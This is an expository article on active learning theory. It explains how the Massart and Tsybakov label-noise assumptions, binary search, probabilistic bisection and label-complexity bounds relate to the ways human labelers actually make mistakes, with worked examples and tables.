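# Label-noise assumptions in selective sampling and how human labelers actually err

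## What the theory assumes when it speaks of a noisy label

Selective sampling is a machine learning method in which an algorithm receives a stream of unlabeled inputs and decides, one at a time, whether to ask a person for the label. It is a form of active learning, in which the algorithm chooses which inputs get labeled. The method is attractive because labeling can be expensive. Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, cites ImageNet, a collection of roughly 15 million labeled images that took 48,940 crowd workers in 167 countries more than two years. A large body of theory proves that an algorithm that chooses which labels to request can sometimes learn from far fewer of them. Most of those proofs depend on assumptions about how the person labeling makes mistakes.

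### Classifiers, labelers and queries

In binary classification, the simplest setting, each input x (such as an email or a web page) gets one of two labels, positive or negative. A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to each input. The labeler, whoever answers a label query, may give different answers for the same input, so the theory describes the labeler by a label probability η(x), the probability that the labeler answers "positive" on input x.

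The Bayes classifier gives every input its more probable label, which is positive where η(x) is at least 1/2 and negative elsewhere. No rule has a lower error rate. The label margin, m(x) = |2η(x) − 1|, measures how strongly the labeler's answers on an input favor one label. It is 0 when both labels are equally likely and 1 when the label is certain. An input that the labeler calls positive nine times in ten has a label margin of 0.8.

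Even the Bayes classifier disagrees with some answers if the answers vary, so its error rate is a floor and the useful score is the distance above it. That distance is the excess error: a rule's error rate minus the error rate of the best rule it competes with. Suppose η(x) is above 1/2. The Bayes classifier then errs on x with probability 1 − η(x), the opposite label errs with probability η(x), and the difference is 2η(x) − 1, which is the label margin. Adding up over all inputs gives

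excess error = ∫ m(x) dP(x),

where P is the distribution of the inputs and the integral runs over the inputs on which the rule and the Bayes classifier differ. A mistake on a near coin flip costs almost nothing by this measure.

Label complexity is the number of label queries a learner needs to reach a given excess error ε. Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, define the worst-case version for a family of distributions and a small failure probability δ. It is the smallest query budget n for which some single algorithm, on every distribution in the family, produces a classifier with an error rate within ε of the best available classifier's, with probability at least 1 − δ. A noise assumption restricts which distributions the family contains, so an assumption that allows fewer kinds of labeler can lower the required budget.

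In selective sampling, an active learner sees inputs one at a time and must decide whether to request each label as the input arrives. In pool-based active learning, it has a large collection of unlabeled inputs and may request the label of any of them. A more permissive protocol lets the learner invent inputs and request their labels, although Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford (2006), in *Agnostic Active Learning*, point out that hired humans have difficulty labeling synthetic examples. Hanneke and Yang prove their results for pool-based learning and note that they also hold for selective sampling.

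### Finding a threshold

One small problem illustrates most of the ideas. Inputs fall uniformly on the interval from 0 to 1, and an unknown threshold θ* lies somewhere on it. An input is positive if it is at or above θ* and negative otherwise. The learner has to locate θ*. If its estimate is off by 0.01 and the labels contain no noise, it misclassifies 1% of inputs.

With random labeling, the learner can locate θ* to within ε only when labeled inputs happen to land that close to it. A random input lands in a given interval of length ε with probability ε, so this takes about 1/ε labels. In binary search, the learner first queries the label of 0.5. A positive label means θ* is in the left half, and a negative label means it is in the right half. The learner then queries the midpoint of the remaining half and repeats. Each label halves the interval, so binary search needs only about log₂(1/ε)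 labels.

| Target excess error ε | Random labeling, about 1/ε | Binary search, about log₂(1/ε) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 labels | 7 labels |
| 0.001 | 1,000 labels | 10 labels |

Castro and Nowak give a tighter bound in *Upper and Lower Error Bounds for Active Learning*. After n noiseless labels, the error is at most 2^−(n+1), because the learner can guess the midpoint of the remaining interval. This reduces the number of labels in each row by one.

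Binary search as described constructs the points it queries, but it also saves labels on real inputs. Dasgupta, in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*, draws a pool of about 1/ε unlabeled points and orders them along the line. Their hidden labels form a run of negatives followed by a run of positives, and binary search over the pool finds the switch. The learner still needs as many inputs as before, but it requests very few labels.

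The learner does nearly as well when inputs arrive in a stream. Balcan and colleagues describe the selective sampling algorithm of Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, which keeps every classifier that fits the answers so far and queries an input only if they disagree about it. For a threshold, this means querying only inputs that fall between the highest known negative and the lowest known positive. The i-th input falls in that gap with probability at most 2/i, since it must lie closer to θ* than every earlier input on its side. If the threshold is in the middle of the interval, the expected number of queries is about 9 among the first 100 inputs and about 14 among the first 1,000. The labels of the other inputs follow from those the learner already has, so it loses no information by skipping them.

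Thresholds are a favorable case. Dasgupta also considers inputs on a circle and classifiers that cut the circle with a straight line. If the negative side is a tiny arc of probability ε, the learner has to find a point in that arc before it can search for the arc's ends, and every strategy needs on the order of 1/ε labels. So selective sampling can fail to save labels even when there is no noise.

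Now suppose θ* is 0.3 and the labeler makes one mistake, answering "negative" when asked about 0.5. Binary search discards the left half, which contains the threshold. It then queries 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625, gets the correct answer "positive" each time, and closes in on 0.5. The resulting rule is wrong on every input between 0.3 and 0.5, a fifth of the total, and no number of further correct answers would change that. A mistake on the k-th query, with all later answers correct, can make the rule wrong on up to 2^−k of the inputs, so earlier mistakes can cause larger errors.

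A labeler who errs independently on 5% of queries has a 30% chance of making at least one mistake in 7 queries and a 40% chance in 10. A more accurate threshold takes more queries, so the search becomes more likely to fail. One mistake does less harm when the points to label are chosen at random. Among 100 such points, about twenty correct positives would lie between 0.3 and 0.5, and a learner that picks the threshold contradicting the fewest labels would ignore the one wrong answer.

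The search is both quick and fragile because a single answer may eliminate a hypothesis for good. Balcan and colleagues add that most active learning strategies are "noise seeking" on many natural problems, because the inputs that best separate two classes also tend to have the least reliable labels. Practical methods have a similar problem. In many settings they do well with a few labels but fall behind random labeling as the number grows. Castro and Nowak, in *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning*, take this as a sign that the first few labels often mislead the learner.

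### The argument that selective sampling saves human labels

Theorists have modified binary search to tolerate errors while keeping much of its reduction in the number of labels needed. Each modified version relies on specific assumptions about the errors. Applying these results to human labelers requires roughly the following premises.

1. On most inputs one answer is clearly more probable than the other.
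2. The learner's class, the set of rules it chooses from, contains the right rule.
3. The more probable answer is the correct one.
4. Answers are independent draws from a probability that does not change.
5. Being selected for a query does not change how the labeler errs on an input.

If all five assumptions hold, a learner that chooses its queries should reach a given excess error with far fewer human labels than it would need if examples were chosen at random, provided the hypothesis class allows such a reduction, as thresholds do.

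Donmez and Carbonell (2008) gave an earlier list of assumptions in *Proactive learning*. They objected that active learning assumes a single labeler who is never wrong, always willing to answer, and either free or equally expensive on every query. The theory of noisy labels has since dropped the assumption that the labeler is never wrong. The five premises mostly describe what replaced that assumption, and they don't cover the cost of labels.

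### Where the premises enter the mathematics

Castro and Nowak write the fourth premise down as assumption A1 of their setup. The i-th answer Yᵢ is positive with probability η(Xᵢ), where Xᵢ is the i-th queried input, and the answers are conditionally independent given the inputs. Nothing in η refers to time, so the labeler's thousandth answer follows the same law as the first. (Taken literally the independence clause is awkward, since in a binary search the position of the second query gives away the first answer. The reading the proofs need is that each answer is a fresh draw from η(Xᵢ), whatever came before.)

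A1 makes it useful to ask the same question more than once. If a labeler is right 70% of the time on some input, and the errors are independent, the majority of nine answers is right about 90% of the time. If the labeler makes the same error every time the input appears, nine answers provide no more information than one.

The fifth premise, which is not stated separately, is that the way inputs are chosen does not affect how the labeler answers a given input. Castro and Nowak define passive sampling, where the choice of inputs ignores the answers, and active sampling, where each input may depend on all earlier inputs and answers. They use A1, with the same η, for both, so moving from random to chosen queries changes only which inputs the labeler sees. The premise is even clearer in Hanneke and Yang's version, where each item in the pool has a label drawn in advance and hidden until the learner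 requests it. A request therefore cannot influence the answer, and asking again about the same item returns the same label, so a second opinion has to come from another item.

The second premise restricts the Bayes classifier. In the threshold problem, Castro and Nowak assume that η crosses 1/2 once, from below, which makes the Bayes classifier a threshold. A labeler who answers "positive" only between 0.3 and 0.6 breaks that assumption, and no threshold rule can then get everything right, however many labels the learner collects. Hanneke and Yang require the Bayes classifier to lie in the learner's class under both of the standard noise conditions, Massart's and Tsybakov's. A problem that meets this requirement is called well-specified. They drop the requirement in the agnostic setting, where they assume nothing about the noise and the learner only has to compete with the best rule in its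 class. Definitions of excess error therefore differ. Castro and Nowak subtract the error of the Bayes classifier, while Zhu subtracts the error of the best rule in the class, as do Hanneke and Yang. The two definitions agree whenever the problem is well-specified.

The third premise, that the labeler's usual answers are correct, is easy to miss, and no theorem needs it. The formal setup contains no correct answer apart from the labeler's answers. In Zhu's formulation, the labeler draws each label from the same conditional distribution that defines the error rate, so a classifier that reproduces the labeler's usual answers is optimal by definition. If the true threshold is 0.3 but the labeler consistently applies 0.4, the learner converges on 0.4 after very few labels. Its excess error goes to zero, as the proof guarantees, but it misclassifies a tenth of all inputs and is a bad classifier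 for a user who wanted the true threshold.

The noise conditions express the first premise as inequalities. Massart's condition requires the label margin to stay above a fixed positive value on every input. Tsybakov's condition allows the margin to shrink to zero, provided that inputs with a small margin are rare enough.

### Two meanings of "margin"

Papers in this field use "margin" for two different quantities. One is the label margin, a gap between probabilities. The other is the distance from an input to the decision boundary, which in the threshold problem is |x − θ*|. Castro and Nowak put both into a single condition on inputs near the threshold:

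|η(x) − 1/2| ≥ μ |x − θ*|^(κ−1), with μ > 0 and κ ≥ 1.

The left side is half the label margin, and the right side is a power of the distance to the threshold. The exponent κ controls how quickly the label margin may shrink as the distance shrinks. At κ = 1 the distance drops out, and the labeler is reliable right up to the threshold. At κ = 2 the label margin may fall to zero in proportion to the distance. For the simulation in their first paper, Castro and Nowak set η(x) = 1/2 + (x − θ*)/2, which makes the label margin equal to the distance.

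With a real labeler, an input can be far from the boundary and still have a small label margin. If θ* is still 0.3 and the labeler says "positive" only 55% of the time on a patch of inputs around 0.8, those inputs are about 0.5 from the boundary but have a label margin of only 0.1. For inputs far from the threshold, Castro and Nowak add a companion condition that keeps |η(x) − 1/2| above a fixed positive floor. This rules out a distant patch of pure coin flips, but it allows the patch at 0.8 as long as the floor is no higher than 0.05. Whether human labelers satisfy the condition is an empirical question. From here on, "label margin" always means the probability gap, not the distance to the boundary.

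### Three things called noise

The word "noise" also covers ambiguous inputs, slips and disagreement between labelers. *Active Learning with Oracle Epiphany*, by Huang, Vartanian and colleagues, illustrates ambiguity with a person who is sorting web pages by whether they are about basketball and does well until a page selling basketball jerseys turns up. The person has read the page correctly, but the category isn't defined precisely enough to settle the label. A slip occurs when the labeler knows the answer but presses the wrong key, or misreads the page. In disagreement, each labeler gives a steady answer, but the answers differ from one person to the next. Some of this disagreement is human label variation, meaning differences that reflect plausible readings of the input rather than mistakes.

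Wavering, carelessness and disagreement between labelers can all produce the same label probability. For example, when η(x) = 0.7, one labeler may waver over the jersey page and say "positive" seven times out of ten. Another may be certain that the answer is positive but carelessly give the wrong answer three times out of ten. Or the query may go at random to one of ten people, seven of whom always say "positive" and three of whom never do. A single query is not enough to distinguish these cases, and they are equivalent under A1.

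The three cases differ when the learner repeats a question. Repetition averages out the careless labeler's slips and recovers an answer that already existed. With the wavering labeler, it gives a better estimate of the 0.7 probability of answering "positive", but it is less clear that "positive" is then the truth about the page. In the divided group, asking the same person again adds nothing, and asking everyone produces a vote. The third premise is reasonable for slips that occur less than half the time. For the jersey page, or for a group that splits seven to three on principle, someone must first decide what "correct" means.

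Some noise has sources other than the labeler. Castro and Nowak mention measurement error in the features, and features too weak to separate the classes near the boundary. A radiologist who sees the whole scan may label it with confidence, while a learner that receives only a few numbers from each scan finds the same numbers paired with different labels, as if the labeler were unreliable. Balcan and colleagues also list a poor match between the learner's hypothesis class and the target as a source of noise, alongside genuine randomness and adversarial answers.

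Huang and colleagues think the standard model of the labeler, a random draw from a fixed conditional distribution, is popular largely because it is convenient for analysis. They cite experiments in which people decline to answer hard queries, or give answers that depend on the earlier queries and their order. The standard model doesn't allow for declined queries, because every query in it returns a label. Answers that depend on earlier queries directly contradict A1, and they also cast doubt on the fifth premise, since an active learner chooses which queries come earlier.

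## Bounded noise: the Massart condition

The Massart condition, named after the statistician Pascal Massart, assumes that one answer is clearly more probable than the other for every input. Let the flip rate r(x) be the probability that the labeler's answer on x differs from the Bayes classifier's. It equals the smaller of η(x) and 1 − η(x), so it never exceeds 1/2. The label margin is m(x) = 1 − 2r(x).

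### Constant and varying flip rates

Under random classification noise, which Dana Angluin and Philip Laird introduced in 1988, the flip rate is the same number β < 1/2 on every input. *Rare-Tail Statistics For Learning Biased Gaussian Halfspaces with Label Noise* (Mazumdar, Mukherjee and Vardhan, 2026) describes a pool of labelers that would produce this noise. With probability 2β, a label comes from someone who answers at random without looking at the input. Half of those answers are right by chance, so if everyone else is accurate, the flip rate is β on every input.

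Massart noise requires only that the flip rate r(x) be at most β on every input, which keeps the label margin at 1 − 2β or above. Someone who sorts English email perfectly but gets a fifth of the French messages wrong satisfies it with β = 0.2. Hanneke and Yang call this bounded noise, and their definition allows exceptions only on a set of inputs with probability zero.

On every input, a Massart labeler is at least as accurate as a labeler with a constant flip rate of β. One might expect learning to get easier, and in terms of labels it gets no harder. The computation does get harder, because many algorithms use the data only through averages. Code the labels as +1 and −1, write f* for the Bayes classifier, and take the average of Y·g(X) for some function g of the input. With a constant flip rate,

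E[Y·g(X)] = (1 − 2β) · E[f*(X)·g(X)],

so the noise shrinks every such average by the same factor, and the learner can divide it out. Michael Kearns built a general result on this idea: any algorithm that needs only averages of this kind, known as statistical queries, can run on data with random classification noise. Under Massart noise the average is E[m(X)·f*(X)·g(X)], and the unknown label margin now sits inside it as a weight that varies with the input. Suppose two kinds of input carry equally strong evidence about the rule, with label margins of 1 and 0.2. In the data, one looks five times as informative as the other, and no single correction fixes both.

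### Probabilistic bisection

Unlike binary search, Michael Horstein's probabilistic bisection, which dates from 1963, never eliminates any part of the interval. It keeps a probability density over all possible positions of the threshold and shifts weight after each answer. Frazier, Henderson and Waeber (2016), in *Probabilistic bisection converges almost as quickly as stochastic approximation*, set out the steps, which for a labeler with flip rate β come to this:

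1. Start with a density that is positive on the whole interval, such as the uniform one.
2. Query the median, the point with half of the probability on each side.
3. If the answer is "positive", θ* probably lies to the left, so multiply the density on the left by 2(1 − β) and on the right by 2β. If the answer is "negative", swap the two factors.
4. Return to step 2. When the labels run out, report the median.

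Step 3 is Bayes' rule. With β = 0 the factors are 2 and 0, and the method becomes binary search.

Castro and Nowak illustrate the first update with θ* = 1/4. With β = 0.2, the search might continue as follows if the labeler gets the second answer wrong.

| Query | Answer | New median |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | positive, correct | 0.3125 |
| 0.3125 | negative, wrong | 0.430 |
| 0.430 | positive, correct | 0.356 |
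| 0.356 | positive, correct | 0.305 |

After the mistake, binary search would never again look below 0.3125. Probabilistic bisection returns there after two correct answers.

The speed of the search depends on how fast the density at the true threshold grows. A correct answer multiplies it by 2(1 − β) and a wrong one by 2β. On a logarithmic scale the average gain per answer is

(1 − β)·log₂(2(1 − β)) + β·log₂(2β) = 1 − H(β) bits,

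where H(β) = −β·log₂β − (1 − β)·log₂(1 − β) is the entropy of a coin with bias β. The gain is 1 bit for a perfect labeler, 0.28 bits at β = 0.2 and 0.03 bits at β = 0.4. Information theorists know 1 − H(β) as the capacity of a channel that flips each transmitted bit with probability β. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) gives log₂(N)/(1 − H(β)) as the natural target for finding one of N positions, and also as a lower bound when the flip rate is constant.

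### What the guarantee costs

Horstein's method works very well in practice, according to Castro and Nowak, but it is hard to analyze. Exponential convergence long remained a conjecture, which Frazier and colleagues report is now proved. Marat Burnashev and Kamil Zigangirov had found a way around the difficulty in 1974. They restricted the queries to a grid and made the updates more cautious, using a parameter α smaller than µ = 1/2 − β. In effect, the algorithm treats the labeler as having flip rate 1/2 − α, which is worse than the true bound. After n answers, the probability that the estimate misses θ* by more than the grid spacing Δ is at most qⁿ/Δ, where

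q = (1 + 2µ)/(2 + 4α) + (1 − 2µ)/(2 − 4α).

The result needs only Massart's cap, so the flip rate may vary below it. Castro and Nowak turn it into a bound on excess error. The expected distance from θ* is at most Δ + qⁿ/Δ, and choosing Δ = q^(n/2) makes the two terms equal. With the best choice of α, this gives

expected excess error ≤ 2·(1/2 + 1/2·√(1 − 4µ²))^(n/2).

The quantity in the outer parentheses is 0.9 at β = 0.2 and about 0.99 at β = 0.4. Solving for n gives the number of labels that guarantees a given target.

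| Cap on flip rate β | Labels for excess error 0.01 | Labels for excess error 0.001 | Each further factor of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 22 | about 7 |
| 0.2 | 101 | 145 | about 44 |
| 0.4 | 1,044 | 1,498 | about 454 |

The error still falls exponentially at β = 0.4, but a labeler who errs twice as often costs about ten times as many labels.

The figures in the table are loose guarantees. Without noise, the bound gives 16 labels, while binary search needs only 6. The capacity formula with N = 1/ε gives about 24 and 36 labels at β = 0.2, and 229 and 343 at β = 0.4, roughly a quarter of the table's figures. This comparison is rough, because finding the right cell of a grid is not quite the same task as making the expected error small. But the gap between the two labelers is still about tenfold, so it isn't an artifact of a loose proof.

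Random labeling takes about 1,000 labels to reach 0.001 even with a perfect labeler. The guarantee for β = 0.2 is well below that, but the guarantee for β = 0.4 is higher, at 1,498 labels. This comparison favors random labeling, which would also need more than 1,000 labels from such a poor labeler. At a target of 0.00001, random labeling takes about 100,000 labels, while the guarantee for β = 0.4 is 2,405. With an unreliable labeler, the exponential rate clearly saves labels only when the target is very small.

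The algorithm also needs β as an input. The best α for β = 0.2 is 1/6, which corresponds to an assumed flip rate of one third. If the labeler errs 40% of the time, q is 1.05, so the bound grows with every label and guarantees nothing. Setting β too high is safer but requires many more labels, as the table shows.

Frazier and colleagues have a more basic doubt about the constant reliability in Horstein's model. In the root-finding problems they study, the labeler's accuracy usually falls toward 1/2 as the query approaches the target, which also violates Massart's condition and leads to Tsybakov's. They repair the method by repeating each query until a statistical test determines which answer is more probable. The number of repeats grows at least as fast as the inverse square of the distance between the labeler's accuracy and 1/2. The repair also depends on the answers being independent.

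### Beyond thresholds

For a general class of rules, Hanneke and Yang bound the label complexity under Massart noise from both sides. Up to constant factors, it is at least

1/(1 − 2β)² · max{ min{s, (1 − 2β)/ε} · β·log(1/δ), d }

and at most

1/(1 − 2β)² · min{ s, (1 − 2β)·d/ε } · polylog(d/(εδ)),

where polylog stands for a power of the logarithm. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The star number s is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains one central rule and, for each input, another rule that differs from the central one on that input and on none of the others.

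The factor 1/(1 − 2β)² accounts for the extra labels that noise requires. It equals 2.8 at β = 0.2 and 25 at β = 0.4, a ninefold difference that agrees well with the table. Both this factor and the repeats in the modified bisection method arise because telling a coin with bias 1/2 + µ from a fair one takes on the order of 1/µ² tosses. Hanneke and Yang's learner gets only one label per item, so it divides the inputs into cells where the Bayes classifier is nearly constant, requests labels for several inputs in the same cell, and treats the majority answer as noiseless.

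The star number s determines whether any large saving exists. Thresholds have a star number of 2, so the label complexity grows only as a power of log(1/ε). Rules that answer "positive" on an interval have an infinite star number. If the central rule answers "negative" on all the inputs under consideration, a tiny interval around any one of them changes only that answer. The label complexity then grows as 1/ε, as with Dasgupta's tiny arcs on a circle. If the intervals must have width at least w, the star number is about 2/w, and the exponential saving returns once 1/ε is well above 2/w. Massart's condition therefore preserves a saving that the class of rules already allowed but can't create one.

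Linear separators in two or more dimensions also have an infinite star number. But Hanneke and Yang's bounds are for the worst possible distribution of inputs, and learning a linear separator can take far fewer labels when the inputs are spread out evenly.

### Halfspaces and the cost of computation

Hanneke and Yang count labels and ignore running time, but running time has been the main obstacle for halfspaces under Massart noise. A halfspace is a classifier that divides the input space with a flat boundary and labels one side positive. It is homogeneous if the boundary passes through the origin.

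In 2015, Pranjal Awasthi, Maria-Florina Balcan, Nika Haghtalab and Ruth Urner gave an early polynomial-time algorithm. According to Mazumdar and colleagues, it brings the excess error of a homogeneous halfspace down to any ε when the inputs are uniform on a ball, but only for β below 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, which allows fewer than two errors per million answers. Later algorithms removed this restriction. According to *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2026), homogeneous halfspaces can be learned in polynomial time when the inputs are Gaussian in d dimensions. General halfspaces take about d^(log(1/ε)) time, and a matching lower bound holds for all statistical-query algorithms.

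Without assumptions about the inputs, efficient algorithms achieve much less. Diakonikolas and Zarifis (2025), in *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, study passive learning from random examples, with no input closer than a distance γ to the boundary. The ideal is the Bayes classifier's error rate, which equals the average flip rate. Their algorithm guarantees only β + ε, the maximum flip rate plus a small ε, and they cite strong evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm can do better. For example, if a labeler errs 40% of the time on one input in a hundred and never on the rest, the average flip rate is 0.4%, but the guarantee is just over 40%.

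Diakonikolas and Zarifis reduce the number of examples an efficient algorithm needs from about 1/(γ⁴ε³) to about 1/(γ²ε²), ignoring logarithms. Directly minimizing the number of misclassified examples is intractable, so they minimize a series of convex functions instead, each reweighted around the current guess to approximate the error count more closely. There is evidence that no efficient algorithm can do much better than 1/ε², although 1/ε would suffice with unlimited computing time.

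The hardness evidence concerns learners that receive random examples, so it doesn't necessarily apply to learners that choose their queries. Mazumdar and colleagues know of only one kind of efficient learner that reaches excess error ε for general halfspaces under Massart noise when the inputs aren't Gaussian. This kind uses both label queries and comparison queries, which ask the labeler to compare two inputs.

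For Gaussian inputs, about d·log(1/ε) noiseless labels are enough to actively learn a homogeneous halfspace, whose boundary passes through the origin. Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma (2025) prove in *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* that the saving from choosing which labels to request largely disappears when the boundary may lie away from the origin. If p is the share of inputs on the smaller side, a learner that picks from a pool of m inputs needs roughly d/(p·log m) labels, so it can't do much better than random labeling unless the pool is exponentially large in d. The learner first has to find examples of the rare class, which takes about 1/p queries each. In high dimensions, inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another, so finding one rare example barely helps the learner find the next, and it needs about d of them. The bound holds for noiseless labels, so it also holds under Massart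 noise, which includes the noiseless case.

Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma avoid the bound by using membership queries, where the learner constructs its own inputs. Ignoring logarithms, their algorithm needs about 1/p + d queries when p is above ε. With d = 100 and p = 0.01, that is 200 queries instead of 10,000. The algorithm assumes nothing about the noise, but it guarantees only an error of at most a constant multiple of the best halfspace's error, plus ε. It also requires people to label synthetic examples, which they find difficult.

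### When most labelers are wrong about the same thing

Massart's condition caps the probability of a wrong label at a constant below one half on every input. Suppose most labelers give the wrong answer on one recognizable type of input that makes up 5% of the total. Whether this violates the condition depends on which rules the learner can choose from.

In the threshold problem, suppose the correct threshold is 0.3 and labelers err 20% of the time on most inputs. But on one interval of width 0.05, where the correct answer is "positive", 70% of labelers say "negative".

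If the patch runs from 0.3 to 0.35, the Bayes classifier becomes a threshold at 0.35, just as it shifts when a labeler consistently applies the wrong threshold. The flip rate in the patch, measured against the new threshold, is 0.3, so Massart's condition holds with β = 0.3. The bisection guarantee then requires 249 labels instead of 101 to reach an excess error of 0.01. A stronger consensus on the wrong answer would make the problem look easier. If 95% of labelers said "negative", the flip rate in the patch would be 0.05, and β could stay at 0.2.

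If the patch runs from 0.6 to 0.65, the condition fails. The Bayes classifier now switches from negative to positive at 0.3, back at 0.6 and forward again at 0.65. Hanneke and Yang's version of the condition fails because this classifier isn't a threshold, so the problem is no longer well-specified. Diakonikolas and Zarifis define Massart noise relative to some rule in the class, and their version fails because every threshold disagrees with the majority somewhere. The best threshold is still the correct one, 0.3, since moving it to 0.65 would remove 0.02 of error in the patch and add 0.18 elsewhere. A learner with enough random labels would find 0.3. Bisection can end up at 0.65 after an early mistake, because most labels are negative just below that point and positive just above it, as they would be if the threshold were there. The resulting rule is wrong on 35% of inputs.

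A richer class that allows three switches contains the majority's rule, so Massart's condition holds again, but the learner reproduces the labelers' mistake. Checking the condition against the labels doesn't reveal this mistake. The 2026 paper on testable learning pairs a learner for Gaussian inputs with a test that rejects data when it cannot certify a near-optimal error. If the majority's rule is a halfspace and the flip rates stay below the cap, the test will very probably accept, whatever the correct answers are.

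If labelers split evenly between "positive" and "negative" on a patch of inputs, the flip rate there is exactly 1/2, so no β below 1/2 satisfies the Massart condition. This is true wherever the patch lies, even if it contains only one input in a million.

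## Noise that grows near the boundary: the Tsybakov condition

Massart's condition fails in the extreme case where labels split evenly on a patch of inputs, but it also fails for a more ordinary labeler, whose accuracy drops gradually toward 1/2 as inputs approach the boundary. Castro and Nowak simulated such a labeler, with a label margin equal to the input's distance from the threshold. This labeler is right 75% of the time at a distance of 0.5, 55% of the time at 0.1 and 50.5% of the time at 0.01. For any β below 1/2, the error rate exceeds β on inputs close enough to the threshold.

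The Tsybakov condition allows a labeler's answers to come arbitrarily close to a coin flip on some inputs, as long as those inputs are rare.

### The condition and its exponents

The condition requires constants c > 0 and ρ > 0 such that, for every t > 0,

P(m(x) ≤ t) ≤ c·t^ρ.

The left side is the probability that a random input has a label margin of t or less. With c = 1 and ρ = 1, at most 10% of inputs have a label margin of 0.1 or less, and at most 1% have one of 0.01 or less. A larger ρ makes uncertain inputs rarer. The condition approaches Massart's as ρ grows without limit and stops excluding anything as ρ falls to zero.

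Tsybakov's condition, like Massart's, fails if labelers split evenly on a patch of positive probability, because the left side never falls below that probability while the right side goes to zero with t. If labelers split 55 to 45 on a patch, the condition can still hold with a large enough c, wherever the patch lies. Such a patch can raise the number of labels a learner needs, but it doesn't change how fast that number grows as the target error shrinks.

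Castro and Nowak's geometric condition, |η(x) − 1/2| ≥ μ|x − θ*|^(κ−1), expresses the same idea through the distance to the threshold. To translate it, suppose that inputs are uniform and the two sides are equal. The label margin is then 2μ|x − θ*|^(κ−1), which is at most t when x lies within (t/2μ)^(1/(κ−1)) of the threshold. Those inputs fill an interval of at most twice that length, so

P(m(x) ≤ t) ≤ 2·(t/2μ)^(1/(κ−1)).

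Hence ρ = 1/(κ − 1). The labeler described above has κ = 2 and μ = 1/2, which gives a bound of 2t and ρ = 1.

Hanneke and Yang write the exponent ρ as α/(1 − α), so their α equals 1/κ. The table converts between the three parameters and shows the largest share of inputs that can have a label margin of 0.1 or less when c = 1.

| κ | ρ | α | Inputs with a label margin of 0.1 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
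| 1 (Massart) | ∞ | 1 | none |
| 1.5 | 2 | 2/3 | 1% |
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 10% |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 32% |
| 10 | 1/9 | 1/10 | 77% |

### Why the saving shrinks

A learner saves labels by asking about inputs near the boundary, since it can infer the other labels. Under Tsybakov noise, answers are also least reliable near the boundary. At a distance of 0.1, the labeler with κ = 2 has a label margin of 0.1, and finding the more probable answer takes on the order of 1/0.1² = 100 queries. At a distance of 0.01, it takes on the order of 10,000.

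Castro and Nowak calculate how many labels the learner needs by comparing two possible labelers, one with its threshold at 0 and the other at a small distance t. Their label probabilities are identical beyond t, so only queries between 0 and t can distinguish them. In that interval the probabilities differ by about t^(κ−1), ignoring constants. The number of tosses needed to distinguish two nearly fair coins is about one over the square of the difference in their probabilities of heads, so the learner needs about 1/t^(2κ−2) labels from the interval. If it picks the wrong labeler, its excess error is about t^κ, because it misclassifies a stretch of length t where the label margin is about t^(κ−1).

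A learner that chooses its queries can place all n in the interval. The smallest t it can resolve is then about n^(−1/(2κ−2)), so its excess error is about n^(−κ/(2κ−2)). If the points to label are drawn at random, only a fraction t of them fall in the interval, so the learner needs about 1/t^(2κ−1) labels in total, and its excess error is about n^(−κ/(2κ−1)). No learner can improve on these rates in the worst case, and known algorithms match them up to logarithmic factors.

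Choosing queries therefore gains only a factor of 1/t, where t is the width of the region in which queries are useful. For a target excess error ε, t is about ε^(1/κ). With ε = 0.01, t is about 0.1 for κ = 2 and 0.63 for κ = 10. When the region covers most of the interval, choosing queries helps little because most random points already fall in it.

| κ | Chosen labels, ε = 0.01 | Random labels, ε = 0.01 | Chosen labels, ε = 0.001 | Random labels, ε = 0.001 |
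|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 22 | 460 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 32,000 |
| 3 | 460 | 2,150 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 4,000 | 6,300 | 250,000 | 500,000 |

These figures drop all constants, so they can be used to compare rates but not to predict how many labels a project would need. Each tenfold improvement in accuracy adds a fixed number of labels under Massart noise, but under Tsybakov noise it multiplies the number of labels by 10 at κ = 2 and by about 22 at κ = 3.

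Excess error weights each mistake by the label margin, so the noise does less damage than it would if all mistakes counted equally. With the κ = 2 labeler, a learner can misplace the threshold by 0.14 and still have an excess error of only 0.01.

To reach the faster rate, Castro and Nowak adapt the grid version of probabilistic bisection. With grid spacing Δ, points that aren't too close to the threshold have a label margin of at least about Δ^(κ−1), so the problem resembles Massart noise with a small margin. The analysis fails if a grid point falls on the threshold, where both labels are equally likely. Their algorithm therefore draws a grid cell at random from its current density for the threshold and queries one of four grid points around that cell, so most queries avoid a point on the threshold. In 1,000 simulated runs with κ = 2, this method had lower error than labeling randomly chosen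 points at every number of labels, and both errors fell at the predicted rates.

### When noise makes all classes equally expensive

With perfect labels or under Massart noise, choosing which examples to label saves many labels for thresholds but almost none for intervals. Earlier bounds on label complexity suggested that this gap between easy and hard classes persists under Tsybakov noise.

Hanneke and Yang found that the star number stops mattering once the noise is high enough. For κ of 2 or more, every class with VC dimension d has a label complexity of about d/ε^(2−2α), up to constants and logarithmic factors. Since α = 1/κ, the exponent 2 − 2α equals (2κ − 2)/κ, the same as for thresholds.

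The learner needs labels both to find the rare inputs on which rules differ and to work out the more probable answer on noisy inputs. For intervals, the search takes about 1/ε labels however accurate the labeler is. Resolving the noise takes about 1/ε^(2−2α) labels, which exceeds 1/ε when α is below 1/2 (κ above 2). In that range, the noise determines how many labels every class needs. When κ is below 2, intervals need more labels for the search than for the noise, and the classes differ again. At κ = 1.5 and ε = 0.01, a threshold takes about 22 chosen labels and an interval about 100.

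Choosing queries can therefore help more when labels are noisy than when they are perfect. With perfect labels, learning intervals at ε = 0.01 takes about 100 labels whether or not the learner chooses the queries. At κ = 2, it still takes about 100 labels if the learner chooses the queries, but about 1,000 if they are random. Beyond κ = 2, the number of chosen labels needed also rises, and the advantage shrinks.

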